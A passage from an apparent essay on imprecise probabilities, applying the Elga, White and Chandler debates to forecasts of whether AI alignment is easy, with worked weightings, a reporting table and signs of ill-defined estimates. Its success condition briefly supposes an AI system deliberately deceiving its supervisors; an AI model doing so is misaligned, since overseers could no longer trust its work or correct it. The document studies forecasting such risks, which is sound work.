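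A better rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If she refuses Bet A, she will end up with nothing, because she will also refuse Bet B, whose lowest expected value is −$2.50. If she accepts Bet A, she will also accept Bet B, because the two together guarantee her $5. She can foresee this, so she accepts both. Chandler proves that a person who follows this rule never refuses both bets, provided she expects to choose rationally later, keep the same beliefs and remember what she did. He also shows that a popular, more lenient rule, which permits any option that is best according to at least one credence in the set, still allows her to refuse both.

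In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga agrees that the stricter rule escapes his criticism, but notes that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. That would be awkward for anyone deciding whether to fund alignment research. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele instead reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a rule can acceptably permit refusing both bets as long as it doesn't require this.

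Elga's original argument therefore doesn't rule out imprecise credences, but it shows that anyone who bases a decision on a range of probabilities also needs a decision rule.

Elga's argument is even weaker against a range that comes from several weightings. Nobody can settle the bets until someone fixes the meaning of "easy". Once we choose the training-heavy weighting, the person in the main example has a precise credence of 30%, so she accepts Bet A and refuses Bet B. With the oversight-heavy weighting, she does the opposite. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that imprecise credences can escape Elga's argument if we treat them as a case of vagueness. Whether or not that is right for all imprecise credences, it is a natural way to think about an unsettled definition.

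Elga thinks that a rational person's credence must be precise, but he doesn't think the evidence must permit only one. So someone who agrees with him can still publish a range, if the range shows which precise credences other reasonable people might have.

### White's objection: the painted coin

Roger White, who defends the principle of indifference, has a different objection. Suppose again that a person's credence that alignment is easy ranges from 30% to 70%. A friend who knows the answer writes "alignment is easy" on one side of a fair coin and "alignment is not easy" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. The friend paints over the coin's own markings, so that only the statements are visible, and tosses it.

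Before she looks, her credence in heads is exactly 50%. If the coin shows "alignment is easy", it landed heads only if that statement is true. Her credence in heads then equals her credence that alignment is easy, which ranges from 30% to 70%. If the coin shows "alignment is not easy", her credence in heads also ranges from 30% to 70%. Her precise credence becomes imprecise whichever side she sees, which philosophers call *dilation*.

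White finds this unacceptable. She knows in advance what her credence in heads will be after she looks, so she should apparently have that credence already. This follows from Reflection, a principle that requires people's current credences to match the ones they expect to have later.

A common reply is that the two outcomes only look the same. A committee member who gives "alignment is easy" 30% will have a 30% credence in heads after seeing that statement but 70% after seeing its opposite. Each member satisfies Reflection, and the ranges are identical even though the members have moved in opposite directions. The philosopher James Joyce is the best-known defender of this approach. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Reflection, so its supporters must either reject Reflection or accept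 that the rational credences in White's case are precise.

The reply seems to explain convincingly why the range widens, but the dispute over Reflection remains open. The width of a reported probability range is a poor measure of how much evidence there is, because new information can widen the range without making anyone less informed.

### Comparisons that hold under every weighting

People who disagree about the weighting can still agree on some conclusions. In the example, every combination of method and effort works at least as well in E as in M, and at least as well in M as in H, so the three worlds have the same order of difficulty under any weighting. With τ at 0.5, H can't count as easy, because no method has more than a 0.2 chance of success there. The easy-world probability must then be 0%, 30% or 70%, and the success probability must be between 6% (low-effort theory) and 65% (high-effort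 oversight).

Some evidence also has an effect in the same direction under every weighting. If an experiment ruled out H, the success probability would rise whatever the weights, and the easy-world probability would rise or stay the same. The easy-world probability would rise from 30% to 43% with the training-heavy weighting and from 70% to 100% with the oversight-heavy one.

Other evidence can be good news under one weighting and bad news under another. Suppose new results shift credence from E and H to M, so that the credences in E, M and H become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The easy-world probability falls from 30% to 20% with the training-heavy weighting but rises from 70% to 80% with the oversight-heavy one. The success probability falls from 41% to 38% with the first weighting and rises from 54% to 56% with the second. Two people who agree about what the results mean could therefore disagree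 about whether they are encouraging if they use different weightings.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) recommends a similar test for research decisions, which is to calculate the value of further research under every probability measure the evidence supports. If the developers in the example can choose their method freely and have 10,000 researcher-years to spend on it, oversight is the best method in M, at least ties for the best in E, and is only 5 points worse than new theory in H. Finding out which world is actual before choosing can therefore add at most 5 points to their chance of success, whatever their credences. Raising the budget for oversight from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years adds at least 10 points in every world. Unless the money has a better use elsewhere, they should prefer the larger budget to the information, even if they disagree about how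 likely each world is.

### What to report

A complete statement for the example fits in a short table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Success condition | The system does a human alignment researcher's work for a year without deliberately deceiving its supervisors |
| Definition of "easy" | Typical method |
| Methods | Behavioural training, oversight with interpretability, new theory; anything else has zero weight |
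| Effort | 1,000 or 10,000 additional researcher-years from January 2027, human labour only |
| Weighting and its source | Training-heavy, as a forecast of companies in a race; oversight-heavy, as a forecast of a slowdown with public funding |
| Threshold | 0.5 |
| Easy-world probability | 30% if training-heavy (range 25–35%); 70% if oversight-heavy (range 65–75%) |
| Success probability | 41% if training-heavy (range 39–42%); 54% if oversight-heavy (range 53–55%) |

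The ranges come from varying the credence in M between 0.3 and 0.5, as before. Someone who uses the best-method definition can replace the weighting with a maximum budget.

It is better to give both a best guess and a range, because a best guess is much easier to check against events. Forecasters usually judge a precise probability with a *strictly proper* scoring rule, under which people get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that no such rule with a single number as the score exists for imprecise probabilities. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) is an attempt to extend scoring to sets of probabilities. Lyon's *Vague Credence* (2015) combines precise and imprecise probabilities in one model, on the grounds that they represent different aspects of what a person believes.

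Groups should publish their members' individual answers as well as any average. If one member says 30% because she is using the training-heavy weighting, and another says 70% because he is using the oversight-heavy one, their average of 50% isn't an estimate under either definition. Averaging can cause problems even when everyone uses the same definition. Suppose two people agree that two methods succeed or fail independently, but one gives each method a 1/3 chance of working and the other gives each 2/3. The average for each method is 1/2, so independence would imply a 25% chance that both work. But the two people's own probabilities that both work are 1/9 and 4/9, which average about 28%, so the averaged credences don't treat the methods as independent even though both people do.

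### Signs that a number has no definition

Few people publish a statement as complete as the one above, and a short answer can still have a clear definition behind it. The following signs suggest that it doesn't:

- The speaker can't describe a system that would only just pass the success condition, or one that would only just fail.
- The number stays the same when someone asks about a budget ten times as large, and the speaker can't explain why more effort wouldn't help.
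- The speaker calls the number a measure of technical difficulty but changes it after news about company budgets or an election.
- The speaker defends it with what researchers could do in one sentence and what they will do in the next.
- It comes from counting the scenarios or levels on a list, with no reason for giving them equal shares.
- It comes with a range, but the speaker can't say whether the weighting, the credences or the threshold varies within it.
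- It is the average of a survey that asked people whether alignment is easy and left the word "easy" to them.

A missing weighting is not on this list, because a best-method probability doesn't need one.
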